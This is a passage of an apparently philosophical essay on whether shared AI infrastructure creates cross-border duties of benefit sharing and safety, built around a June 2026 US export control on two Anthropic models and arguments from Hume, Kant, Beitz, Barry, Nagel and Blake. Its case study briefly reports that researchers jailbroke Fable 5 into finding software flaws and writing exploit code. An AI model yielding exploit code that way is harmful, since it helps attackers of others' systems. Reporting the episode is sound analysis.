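# Whether Shared AI Infrastructure Creates Duties Across Borders

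## What countries share when they share AI, and which duties are in question

Most countries now use AI infrastructure they did not build and do not control. The term covers the chips, data centres, cloud services, trained models and access points needed to build or run AI systems. A few companies, mainly American, own most of it, and a few governments can restrict who abroad may use it. Does this arrangement give states and AI companies moral duties to people in other countries? Two possible duties matter most. A duty of benefit sharing would require deliberate efforts to widen international access to AI's resources, systems or profits. A duty to accept safety constraints would require states and companies to accept limits on building, releasing or using AI where those limits reduce the risk of harm.

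Both were at stake in June 2026, when the US government, citing national security, barred foreigners from using two American models. The ban lasted less than three weeks, but it is the clearest case so far of one government withdrawing an AI system from the rest of the world.

### The access order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company gave it only to a few partners who defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the general public, with filters that block dangerous requests for help with hacking.

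On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing an export control, a government rule that limits which foreigners may receive a technology. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to supply either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) notes that no government had aimed an export control at specific AI models before. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models running.

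Lutnick explained the government's action in his letter, citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Reuters saw the letter, and Dawn reported on it in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards), triggered the action. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

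The two sides disagree about how much that mattered. Officials say the company dismissed a serious warning about a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of pleading, Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

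Anthropic first argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws minor. It later tested whether other models could produce the same exploit demonstration, and every one it tried could, including its own smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this block had come without a statutory process or published evidence.

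Anthropic has an interest in its version, and outsiders have had little to check it against. The government had not published the order, its reason or its legal basis when Just Security, a law and policy journal, examined the case. Some of the officials involved seem to have moved towards the company's view. In *The Anthropic episode*, the legal scholar Théodore Christakis cites New York Times reporting that they came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities, though he otherwise leaves open how grave the risk was. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the decision rested on the department's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

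Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The approval covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, as Albergotti and Smith reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that the Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the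 company broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, with a stricter filter that also blocks harmless requests more often.

Many Europeans took this as proof that Washington held a "kill switch". *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports many such reactions, including a warning from Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, that a nation relying on others for its technology can be unplugged overnight. Christakis thinks the label is wrong. The government reportedly first asked Anthropic to pull the model for all users, including Americans. No US law offered a quick way to force that, and the available tool, export control, applies only to foreigners. On his reading, the distinction between Americans and foreigners resulted from the limits of export control, so it isn't evidence of the government's aim.

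That is persuasive for the first two weeks, when Americans had lost the models as well, but less so for the last four days. From 26 June Lutnick was choosing whom to readmit, and he chose American institutions, while on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating over access for its international partners. Whatever the motive, Christakis is also right that nationality is a poor proxy for danger, since the order denied the models to a French hospital's security team but did not apply to American criminals.

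The episode is weak evidence of harm, though, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days and Anthropic's previous best public model, Opus 4.8, was available throughout. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals in his country had been piloting Fable 5, but hospitals don't reorganise around a new tool in three days. The events of June 2026 do show that a single government can withdraw a model from the whole world in an evening. How bad that would be depends on how much people rely on the model and what else they could use.

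### Who controls the layers

Lutnick's order applied at the point of access. There are other layers beneath that point, and the same companies and governments do not always control them.

Chips come first, because they supply compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. The research group Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. The same overview, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, contains a forecast that Huawei, China's leading chipmaker in this field, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. (Nolan gives an Epoch AI figure of roughly 90 per cent for the US and China together. It may count what the two countries control, including data centres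 that their companies own abroad, where the newer estimate counts where chips end up.)

The United States relies on other countries for some of this hardware. Allianz Trade, a credit insurer, found that world exports of AI-related goods doubled from $1.9 trillion in 2014 to $3.8 trillion in 2025. Asia accounts for most of those exports, and American imports have risen sharply, as Cueto (2026) reports in *US AI imports surge, report finds*. For hardware, the leading AI power therefore depends on its suppliers about as much as they depend on its business. Most countries are neither suppliers nor owners, and they buy what the US government permits. A rule of November 2026, summarised in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), extends the chip controls to some remote use of chips.

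Someone who owns no AI chips can rent them, but there are few providers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. In cloud services more broadly, Amazon, Microsoft and Google take about two thirds of what enterprises spend on infrastructure. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* puts their share at 67 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, using data from Synergy Research Group. Synergy's separate shares for the three companies two quarters earlier, reported in TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, add up to 63 per cent. Even the wealthy European Union gets 70 per cent of its cloud computing from outside its borders.

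The tenants include the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* reports that most of them do not own the chips they use. This complicates some of their relationships with the companies that do. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic, sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud, and employs the researchers whose report prompted the June order.

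The United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, which uses Epoch AI's data up to August 2026. Europe has one serious contender, the French company Mistral, whose models lag behind the American ones.

Most people use a model through API access, which means they send requests and receive answers while the model stays on its provider's computers. Only text crosses a border. Several export-control lawyers therefore doubted that Lutnick had the authority to issue his order, since the existing rules did not cover remote use. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) treats the shift from controlling transfers to controlling use as what was really new about the order. The order worked, whatever a court might decide about it. Kessler told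 Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of a model.

The layers also differ in how quickly a cut-off takes effect. Losing API access affects a country immediately, while losing access to new chips affects it over years, as the chips it already has age.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy that no government can take back. Users still need chips, or a cloud company willing to rent them, and still depend on the developer for the next version. The loss in quality may be modest. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote in an open letter against the June order that the Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. A cut-off also makes open-weight models more attractive. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026)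 quotes an expert who says export controls always encourage the development of alternative suppliers.

Open weights protect foreign users from being cut off, but they also remove one way to protect everyone from a dangerous model, which bears on the second of the two duties. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model and the Amazon report had turned out to describe something catastrophic, Lutnick could not have recalled the model.

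### A clinic that runs on a foreign model

People who describe the world as connected tend to conflate three relations. Two parties are in contact when they deal with or affect each other, even if neither would lose much if the relation ended. They are interdependent when each would lose something significant. One party is dependent on the other when it would lose far more than the other would.

An invented case helps to keep these apart. A clinic in a country without a frontier lab has one doctor, three nurses and a waiting room that is full by eight in the morning. Patients describe their symptoms on a tablet in their own language. A foreign company's model, running on the company's computers, then sorts the patients by urgency, a task known as triage. The clinic pays a small fee for each patient. It adopted the system two years ago, when its triage nurse retired, and never replaced her.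 One evening the company's government orders the company to stop serving foreigners. The next morning the waiting room is full, and nobody on the staff is trained in triage.

The clinic depends on the company, because patients may die in the queue when it loses the model that organises its day, while the company would not notice losing such a small customer. If a nurse had only used the model now and then to translate a leaflet, the clinic and the company would only have been in contact. They would be interdependent if the company also needed the clinic, for example because the clinic treats a disease that is rare elsewhere and the company cannot improve its medical product without the corrections that the clinic's doctor sends.

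The size of the loss depends on the alternatives. If an open-weight model of nearly the same quality runs on a computer in the clinic, the order disrupts the doctor's work for a morning. If the nearest substitute is a six-month training course, the loss is much greater. Dependence therefore reflects the clinic, its budget and its own government's foresight as well as the foreign company.

Whether the parties are interdependent also depends on whom one counts as the parties. A frontier lab does not need any single clinic's business, but its foreign customers as a group matter a great deal to it. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the US government runs a flagship programme to promote exports of American AI, which the June order threatened to undermine, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).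 So the United States and its foreign customers may well be interdependent as groups while nearly every individual customer is dependent. Arguments about global justice often start from the interdependence of groups and end with a claim on behalf of a dependent individual. That step needs a defence, since it is not obvious that a patient gains anything from her country's importance as a market.

The clinic example is simplified and slightly loaded, because medicine makes the stakes high and the victims sympathetic. An advertising agency in the same town could depend just as heavily on the same model, but few people would feel that the agency's losing it called for much of a response. Any argument that works only for the clinic may be about sick people, with AI only incidental.

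### Kinds of duty

That worry raises the most important distinction among the duties, which is between duties of humanity and duties of justice. A duty of humanity requires helping people in serious need, whatever one's relation to them. A duty of justice requires giving people what they have a claim to, such as a fair share or fair terms.

Humanity and justice can require different things. If the foreign company and its government owe the clinic only humanity, then they, along with anyone else who can help without undue burden, must ensure that patients do not die for lack of triage. A printed protocol and a trained nurse might fully meet that duty, even if the clinic never regains access to the model. If they owe the clinic justice, it may have a complaint even if every patient survived. It could object that it had no warning, that the terms of service let the company leave at will, or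 that the gains from the system went almost entirely abroad. The advertising agency could make the same objections, as could a London hospital that needs no charity.

Duties also differ in where they come from. People owe some duties to everyone, such as the duty not to poison a stranger's well. Other duties arise from a relation or a past dealing, such as the duty to keep a promise, which is owed to the person who received it. Duties of humanity are owed to everyone, but philosophers disagree about duties of justice. On the relational view, all or some duties of justice arise only between people who stand in a certain relation, such as cooperation or shared subjection to coercion. On the non-relational view, they hold between all people, whether or not they interact.

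Much of the dispute over shared AI infrastructure depends on this disagreement. Someone with a non-relational view can accept that the clinic has strong claims and deny that the foreign model has anything to do with them. Someone with a relational view has to name the relation that matters and show that it applies to the clinic. Candidates include the clinic's vulnerability to a decision in a foreign capital and a foreign government's invitation to rely on its country's AI. Cutting foreigners off without notice looks worse if the government spent money persuading them to build on that AI than if it had never asked.

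Companies and states can do different things, so their duties may differ. A state can tax, sign treaties and make rules that bind every lab on its territory, and most people think it may give its own citizens some priority. A company can set its prices, give notice, keep an older model running as a fallback, or decline to sell a system for uses in which withdrawal would be deadly. It cannot lawfully defy an order like Lutnick's, which threatened criminal and civil penalties. If somebody wronged the users who lost Fable 5, it was more likely the government than Anthropic, but Anthropic may still have owed them something. A company that knows its government can switch off its product may have a duty to tell customers so before they dismiss staff such as the clinic's triage nurse. The clinic's own government probably has the clearest duties, since its job is to protect its people from foreseeable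 failures of basic services.

American and foreign users were both locked out, but they did not have the same political standing. In July, members of Congress questioned Kessler about the order on behalf of voters who could remove them from office, while nobody in the room was accountable to the patients of a foreign clinic. Relational and non-relational views tend to differ on whether this gap is an injustice or just part of living in a world of separate states.

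The benefit and safety duties can also conflict. If the officials were right about the jailbreak, the June order protected people everywhere from cyberattacks by depriving them of a useful tool. Christakis remarks that Europe has itself championed this kind of safety reasoning. A foreigner can consistently demand both secure access to the best models and firm action against dangerous ones, but she will sometimes have to say which she wants more.

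A second clinic ten kilometres up the road has equally ill patients and an equally small budget, but it has no internet connection and has never used a foreign model. If both clinics have the same claims on the company and its government, the connection makes no moral difference, whatever its practical effects. If the connected clinic has further claims, those who defend them need to explain which feature of the connection creates them. The questions are therefore whether sharing AI infrastructure creates duties that would not otherwise exist and, if so, what those duties require.

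## The argument that interdependence creates duties of justice

The oldest answer is that dealing with people is enough to create duties of justice towards them. Two eighteenth-century philosophers held versions of this view but disagreed about what kind of dealing creates these duties.

### Hume and Kant on contact

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume explained justice by its usefulness. By justice he mainly meant the rules of property and promising, which people adopt because they gain by them, first within a family and then among families that join in one society. When separate societies begin to deal with one another for mutual advantage, he wrote, "the boundaries of justice still grow larger", in proportion to the strength of their connections. In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume had concluded that states owe one another a weaker kind of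 justice than individuals do, because a state can get by without foreigners more easily than a person can without other people.

Immanuel Kant argued that because the earth is a sphere, people cannot spread out for ever and must eventually put up with one another. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he derived from this a "cosmopolitan right", which people hold as inhabitants of the earth and not as citizens of a state. This modest right allows a stranger to arrive in another country and offer to trade without being treated as an enemy for doing so. The locals may send him away, provided that this does not destroy him. Kant thought China and Japan had been wise to restrict European traders, given how those traders behaved elsewhere.

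For Hume, the clinic acquires claims of justice when it and the company begin dealings that benefit both. For Kant, the clinic had a right before it bought a tablet, but only a right to ask for access. His proviso about destruction might help a patient who would die in the queue, although he had travellers in mind. Neither philosopher thought that trade gave foreigners a claim to a fair share of the proceeds.

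### From cooperation to fair shares

The American political theorist Charles Beitz made that further claim in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), which developed an article he had published in 1975. He drew on John Rawls's influential account of a just society in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society's main institutions from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own class, talents or generation. He argues that they would choose, among other things, the difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. For example, surgeons may earn more than porters if the higher pay draws people into surgery and leaves the poorest better off than any more equal scheme would.

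Rawls applied the difference principle only within a state. He endorsed familiar rules for relations between states, such as non-intervention and keeping treaties, but these rules do not limit inequality of wealth between countries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) records that this contrast immediately troubled many philosophers, because nobody chooses their country of birth any more than their parents' class.

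Beitz's argument for lifting the restriction runs roughly as follows:

1. Principles of distributive justice apply wherever social activity produces benefits or burdens that would not otherwise exist.
2. The world economy is social activity of this kind.
3. So principles of distributive justice apply to the world economy.
4. If the difference principle is the right principle within a state, it is also the right one for the world economy.

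The first premise revises Rawls's description of society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage, which Beitz finds too narrow. The slaves of ancient Greece did not cooperate willingly and may have gained nothing, yet questions of justice plainly arise about the cities that lived off their work.

For the second premise he points to trade, foreign investment and multinational companies, and to the institutions that govern them, including the monetary system, tariff agreements and international property rules. In 1975 he relied on dependency theory, which holds that poor countries lose by taking part in the world economy. He dropped it in 1979 because his argument did not require showing that the world economy harms the poor. As long as the world economy produces benefits and burdens, they must fall on somebody, and one can ask whether they are divided fairly.

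The fourth step uses the veil of ignorance. If cooperation crosses borders, the people choosing principles should not know their nationality either, and they have the same reasons as before to choose the difference principle. It would favour the worst-off people in the world, whichever countries they live in. Beitz says that this step is conditional, so anyone who rejects Rawls's theory within a country has less reason to accept it globally. In a 1999 afterword, he distinguishes a weak thesis, that some requirement of distributive justice applies internationally, from the strong thesis that this requirement is the difference principle. He regards the weak thesis as more basic.

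The argument's appeal is clearest when foreigners help pay for justice within a rich society. Suppose the United States taxed the foreign earnings of its AI companies and spent the money on hospitals for its own poor. It might then be more just by Rawls's domestic standard, but the patients of the foreign clinic, whose fees supplied some of the money, would have no claim on any of it. Beitz thinks that in such cases a rich country's justice towards its own citizens loses much of its moral significance.

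He uses "interdependence" broadly. Two countries count as cooperating even if the rich one could manage well without the poor one, so the argument also covers one-sided dependence, including the clinic's.

### AI infrastructure as a natural resource

The argument reached AI in 2025, in the Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*. The Maxwell School's *In the News* lists the essay as the work of Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at the school, which belongs to Syracuse University. Silicon borders are his name for the restrictions that a dominant power imposes, on its own authority, on other countries' access to AI infrastructure. He offers three arguments that they threaten global justice:

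- The level playing field argument, which draws on the philosopher Aaron James, is that trade must offer fair gains to all who take part.
- The coercion argument, which draws on Laura Valentini, is that restrictions with severe enough effects fail to treat people with equal respect.
- The resource interdependence argument draws on Beitz.

Himmelreich sums up the third argument as "Where there is interdependence, there must be justice." He writes that AI infrastructure, though human-made, works more and more like a critical natural resource, about as necessary for taking part in the economy as energy, water or trade routes. A shared economy should distribute such an input fairly, and silicon borders might prevent that. He recommends that dominant powers confine their controls to truly strategic technologies and that other countries pool their efforts by region, but he does not ask for unrestricted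 access.

Beitz, however, makes two arguments about global distribution, and natural resources belong to the one that doesn't depend on interdependence. His resource argument applies even to countries that have nothing to do with each other. Nobody who lives above oil or diamonds put them there. A gifted pianist may not deserve her talent either, but it is part of who she is, whereas she would only be lucky to live above a diamond deposit. People behind the veil of ignorance, not knowing whether their own country had any oil, would agree to share resources so that every society had a fair chance of meeting its members' basic needs. This argument depends on resources being found rather than made.

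Fable 5 exists only because engineers trained it and investors paid for it. Anthropic may still owe foreigners a share of what it makes, but not because it found a resource before they did.

Training a model, unlike draining an oil field, also does not leave less for others. Beitz worries about appropriation because latecomers may go without when resources are scarce. But by Himmelreich's own account in the Cairo Review, a model costs a great deal to build and almost nothing to offer to one more user. The lab has therefore taken nothing from the clinic. It could also serve the clinic very cheaply, which makes a refusal harder to excuse, but the ease of helping can already support a duty of humanity.

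The comparison works better for hardware. Two buyers cannot own the same chip, and when most of the world's AI compute is in one country, other countries may well find less for sale. Chips contain minerals and data centres use land and water, so the resource argument applies directly to these resources, though it applies in the same way to the minerals in other manufactured goods, such as washing machines.

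Himmelreich could reply that he was only comparing functions, because economies increasingly cannot do without AI infrastructure, whoever made it. Importance does matter in Beitz's resource argument, but whether AI has that importance depends on what substitutes exist. Water has none, whereas users who lost Fable 5 in June could turn to other models. Himmelreich also accepts that access is valuable mainly to countries whose institutions can use it well. Something similar may be true of oil and minerals, since Beitz notes in his afterword that resource-rich developing countries have tended to grow more slowly than those without such resources.

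The AI version would be stronger without the comparison, because the interdependence argument has always been about what people produce together, not about natural resources. The argument would then be that building, selling and running AI is a worldwide activity with large benefits and burdens, and that its terms must be fair to everyone it affects.

### Whether trade is cooperation

The British philosopher Brian Barry argued in 1982 that trade is not the kind of cooperation that creates duties of justice. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that people have traded pottery and weapons since prehistoric times, but that nobody thinks the Beaker Folk, a people of prehistoric Europe, formed a single enterprise with their trading partners. He adds that the spice trade did not unite East and West.

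According to Beitz, Barry thought duties of fair play come from other sources. One is public goods, which people enjoy collectively. Another is mutual aid that works like insurance, in which people help each other because they may need help themselves. Fellow citizens share plenty of both, but rich and poor countries share little, and the rich would almost certainly lose by joining a scheme that insured everyone in the world against economic misfortune.

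This looks damaging to the argument as applied to AI. The clinic pays a small fee and gets a sorted queue. If that makes the clinic and the company partners in a common enterprise, then buying the tablet also makes the clinic and the tablet's seller partners.

Beitz agrees that exchange alone is not enough. He imagines two self-sufficient societies, one much richer than the other, that begin to swap apples for pears. It would be strange if the first crate of pears obliged the richer society to share all its wealth. The full demands of justice arise, he argues, above a threshold, when people live under institutions that they did not choose and that deeply affect how their lives go. He thinks the world economy passed that threshold long ago, and by 1999 he thought that the growth of international financial and regulatory bodies had strengthened the case. (Others, including Thomas Nagel, think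 that no such institutions suffice without a state behind them.)

Beitz's reply is a good answer for the world economy but a weaker one for AI taken by itself, which so far involves much trade and little common structure. The June order was one government's letter to one company, and the clinic's country belonged to no body that had a say in it. Patent law, trade agreements and cloud contracts form a structure of sorts, but most of it existed before the frontier labs did. So the patients may have claims of justice as participants in the world economy, but Beitz's reply does not show that the tablet's arrival gave them new ones.

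The power to switch off a service for the whole world may itself be an institution, and one that nobody abroad chose. But an objection based on that power no longer relies on cooperation.

Barry's own test also applies to protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, which is close to a public good because a safer internet benefits nearly everyone who uses it. If some countries restrain their labs and others enjoy the safety without imposing any restraints, even Barry could call that unfair. His view may therefore leave more room for a duty to accept safety constraints than for a duty to share benefits.

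### Escape by withdrawing

If contact creates duties, ending contact should end them. Suppose the clinic has claims of justice against the United States because it relies on an American model. The US government could then end those claims with another order like Lutnick's, so it would owe the clinic least by treating it most harshly. A cautious company would anticipate such claims and never sell to poor countries.

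Beitz discusses withdrawal mainly from the weaker party's side. A critic might say that no country has to trade, and that those that do have accepted the terms. (Beitz's examples of countries that had withdrawn are Albania and Cambodia, neither of which made withdrawal look attractive in the 1970s.) He replies that a poor country with one export crop cannot afford to leave and lacks the means to bargain for better terms, so its acceptance means little. Whichever side would lose less by leaving can also use the threat of leaving as power. This answers the critic, but the clinic has to worry that the stronger party will leave.

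Part of the answer is that a company can end a relation fairly or unfairly. A landlord may stop letting rooms, but he cannot evict a tenant of ten years overnight on the grounds that he is no longer a landlord. Because the clinic had the model, it did not replace its triage nurse. The company may therefore owe it notice or help in finding a substitute, and ending the service does not end that duty. Still, a landlord who gives a year's notice is free at the end of it, and presumably so is the company. This reply supports duties about how to end a relation, but not a duty to continue one.

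Some contact cannot end, however, and here Kant's sphere is more useful than Hume's market. The United States can stop foreigners from using a model, but the model will still affect their wages and the security of their computers. Beitz similarly says that poor societies often have no practical way to avoid taking part in the economy on the only terms available. But Kant derived only a right to visit from the inescapable relation of sharing a planet. Beitz's demand for fair shares rests on a closer relation, which a government can loosen if it is willing to accept the losses.

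On Beitz's version, an AI power could not easily escape its duties. If it cut off every foreign clinic from the model, it would still belong to the world economy and so would still have those duties. But that is because the duties never depended on the model, which is the weakness that Barry's objection brought out.

### Users too weak to reciprocate

A harsher problem with Hume's version is that it excludes those too weak to resist. In the same chapter of the *Enquiry*, he imagines rational creatures living among humans, so weak that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He says the laws of humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but people would owe them no justice, because justice exists for its usefulness to those bound by it.

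The clinic is not quite so helpless, but it cannot retaliate, and the company would not notice if it stopped paying. On Hume's account, the United States would owe justice to the Asian countries that supply its AI hardware, perhaps something to the large markets it wants to keep, and only kindness to the clinic. A user's claims would shrink as its dependence grew, although they should grow if dependence is what makes the clinic's position troubling.

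Hume's defenders can point out that his creatures are incapable of *all* resistance, whereas every human society can resist to some degree. Hume also says that Europeans were tempted by their great superiority to throw off the restraints of justice towards the peoples they colonised, and "tempted" suggests that he thought they were wrong. Small countries can also band together, regulate American models or buy Chinese ones. But then the clinic has a claim only if its government bargains successfully.

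Beitz avoids the problem by giving up mutual advantage. He points out that the rich in any country could doubt that they benefit from cooperating with their own poor, and that a theory of justice should not depend on whether they are right. Fair terms are those that people would accept as equals, setting aside the wealth and bargaining power they happen to have. This protects the clinic, but it also makes the rest of the argument look unstable. If people's equality entitles them to fair terms, it is no longer clear why they must first have traded with each other.

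### Whether interdependence is needed at all

In his 1983 article "Cosmopolitan Ideals and National Sentiment", Beitz conceded that the case for applying Rawls's principles globally does not have to rest on any claim about how much countries cooperate. The veil of ignorance represents people as equal moral persons. A moral person needs a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life, and people have both whether or not they trade. Four years earlier, Beitz had criticised the philosopher David Richards for applying the principles globally without linking them to cooperation.

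In the 1999 afterword, Beitz still gives interdependence a role, but a smaller one. He imagines a world with little trade, hardly any international investment and only rudimentary international law. Principles of international distributive justice would have no practical interest there because there would be no institutions for them to regulate. The actual world has such institutions, so the principles matter in practice. On this later view, people have claims because they are moral equals, and interdependence explains only why there are institutions to which those claims apply.

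If duties of justice rest on interdependence, leaving a clinic unconnected to shared AI infrastructure may wrong no one. If they rest on moral equality, as non-relational views also hold, the clinic has claims even without a connection, and its lack of one may itself need to be corrected.

Someone could still defend Beitz's 1979 argument against his revised view of 1983. The natural defence is that the veil of ignorance is meant to find fair terms for institutions, so it does not apply where no institutions exist. Moral equality would then be necessary for duties of justice but not sufficient. This position is coherent, but its defenders need to explain why equals are entitled to a fair share of what existing institutions produce yet have no claim to institutions that would include them.

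### The clinic with no contact, light contact and deep reliance

Suppose first that the clinic has never used a foreign model and that its country is cut off from the world economy. Under Beitz's 1979 argument, its patients then have no claim under a global difference principle. They still have claims of humanity, and under his separate resource argument their society has a claim to a fair share of the world's natural resources. Hardly any real country is so isolated. If Beitz is right about the world economy, patients of an ordinary clinic already have claims of justice before it uses a foreign model.

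If a nurse occasionally uses the model to translate a leaflet, the case is like the trade in apples and pears. The company must deliver what it sold and describe it honestly. For Hume, justice begins to apply to a small degree, since both sides gain a little. For Beitz, little has changed, because the exchange barely affects anyone's welfare and the clinic can stop whenever it likes.

On Hume's account, duties change almost no further when the model takes over triage, because the company still gains only a few small fees. On Beitz's 1979 argument they could change, because patients may now die if the service stops. But his threshold also requires that people live under a structure they did not choose, and the clinic chose its triage system. Whether that choice counts against it depends on the alternatives it had. A clinic that could have run a good open-weight model on its own computer accepted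 the company's terms freely. A clinic that could afford nothing else and had no say in the terms is more like the country with a single export crop.

Even so, one clinic's reliance does not amount to a basic structure. Beitz holds that institutions can matter greatly to people's welfare no matter how little any one person uses them, and he admits he has not fully explained why their requirements should apply in full to people who hardly use them. The threshold therefore applies to whole societies. If most of a country's clinics, schools, banks and ministries came to run on a few foreign models, on terms that nobody there could influence or refuse, AI infrastructure might count as part of the basic structure in its own right. The events of June 2026 do not show whether any country has reached that point, because the older models kept running.

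Crossing the threshold would not entitle the clinic to its triage model. The difference principle favours the world's worst-off people, who are more likely to be patients of the clinic ten kilometres up the road, which has no internet connection but belongs to the same economy. The argument could require the company's government to pay for a nurse at that second clinic before restoring the model at the first.

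## Whether duties of justice need a state or coercion

Many philosophers accept what Beitz says about the reach of the world economy but deny that it gives the clinic's patients a claim to a fair share. They think the most demanding duties of justice depend on a state, either because it forces people to obey it or because its members sustain it together, and that trade does not create either relation. If they are right, an American company that sells triage to a foreign clinic owes it honest dealing and, in an emergency, help. But governments now restrict what such companies may sell abroad, and those restrictions look more like state coercion than trade does.

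### Nagel on coercion in people's own name

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel took the hardest line in "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), which also appeared in Spanish as *El problema de la justicia global* (2015). He was answering the critics who thought that Rawls should object to the accident of being born in a poor country as much as to other accidents of birth. His argument runs roughly as follows:

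1. An arbitrary inequality is not unjust merely because it affects people's lives deeply.
2. It is unjust if the people it affects share responsibility for the system that produces it.
3. Members of a state share this responsibility. The state forces its laws on them, but it also acts in their name and expects them to accept its authority even when they disagree.
4. Because the state asks for their acceptance, they may ask why they should accept the arbitrary inequalities it allows. A state with no answer would be ruling by force alone.
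5. International institutions ask nothing like this of individuals. Governments create them by bargaining, and each government answers to its own people.
6. So the demands of equality apply within states and not between them.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Nagel calls it each member's "dual role" as both a subject of the society and one of those in whose name it exercises authority (quoted in Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being*, 2018).

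Nagel accepts limits on how states may treat foreigners. He holds that everyone has rights against violence and slavery before any state exists, and that everyone must help people in desperate need if they can do so without serious sacrifice. A state that props up an unjust foreign regime commits a secondary offence against justice. He also thinks trade negotiators should temper self-interest with humanity, and he calls it indecent for rich countries to subsidise their farmers when this shuts out the produce of poor ones. But in his view, duties of humanity depend on how badly off people are in absolute terms. Once everyone has a decent minimum, the gap between rich and poor countries creates no further claim. He admits that this view is convenient for people in rich countries, but says that doesn't make it false.

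Nagel also finds the idea that justice comes in degrees less plausible than either full global justice or none. Labour law, currency markets and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which oversees the rules of trade, connect him to the worker in the Philippines who assembles his computer. If justice came in degrees, he might owe this worker some justice, though less than he owes the New Yorker who irons his shirts. Nagel doubts this because he thinks the two parties are only bargaining with each other until somebody rules them both in the name of both. On his view, then, the connected clinic and the clinic ten kilometres up the road have the same claims on the United States.

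### Blake on coercion and autonomy

Michael Blake had reached a similar conclusion in *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy* (2001), but he starts from autonomy, meaning people's control over the course of their own lives. Coercion threatens autonomy because it removes a person's options and subjects her to someone else's will. A state constantly coerces its people through criminal law, taxes and the enforcement of property rights. It can't stop, because people couldn't plan without settled rules, so it must justify its coercion to each person who lives under it.

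Blake argues that the laws a state enforces largely decide who gets what. A poor citizen can ask why she should submit to these property and tax rules when different ones would leave her better off. To answer her, the state must justify her share compared with other people's. A foreign state doesn't impose such a system on her, so it owes her no justification for her relative poverty. It should still be concerned if she is so poor in absolute terms that she can't live autonomously.

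The Canadian political theorist Arash Abizadeh points out in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion* (2007) that Blake's argument shows only that state coercion is enough to create a demand for relative fairness. To exclude foreigners, Blake would also have to show that nothing else creates one. Simon Caney, who replied to Blake in *Coercion, Justification, and Inequality* (2015), thinks that something else does, and that egalitarian principles apply to the whole world.

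Abizadeh adds that states do coerce foreigners. They use force to keep people out, and people sell everything they own and risk their lives to get in. Blake replies that different forms of coercion need different justifications. That seems right, but it means he has to consider what the state does to a foreigner and can't dismiss her complaint just because she is foreign.

### Sangiovanni on keeping a state going

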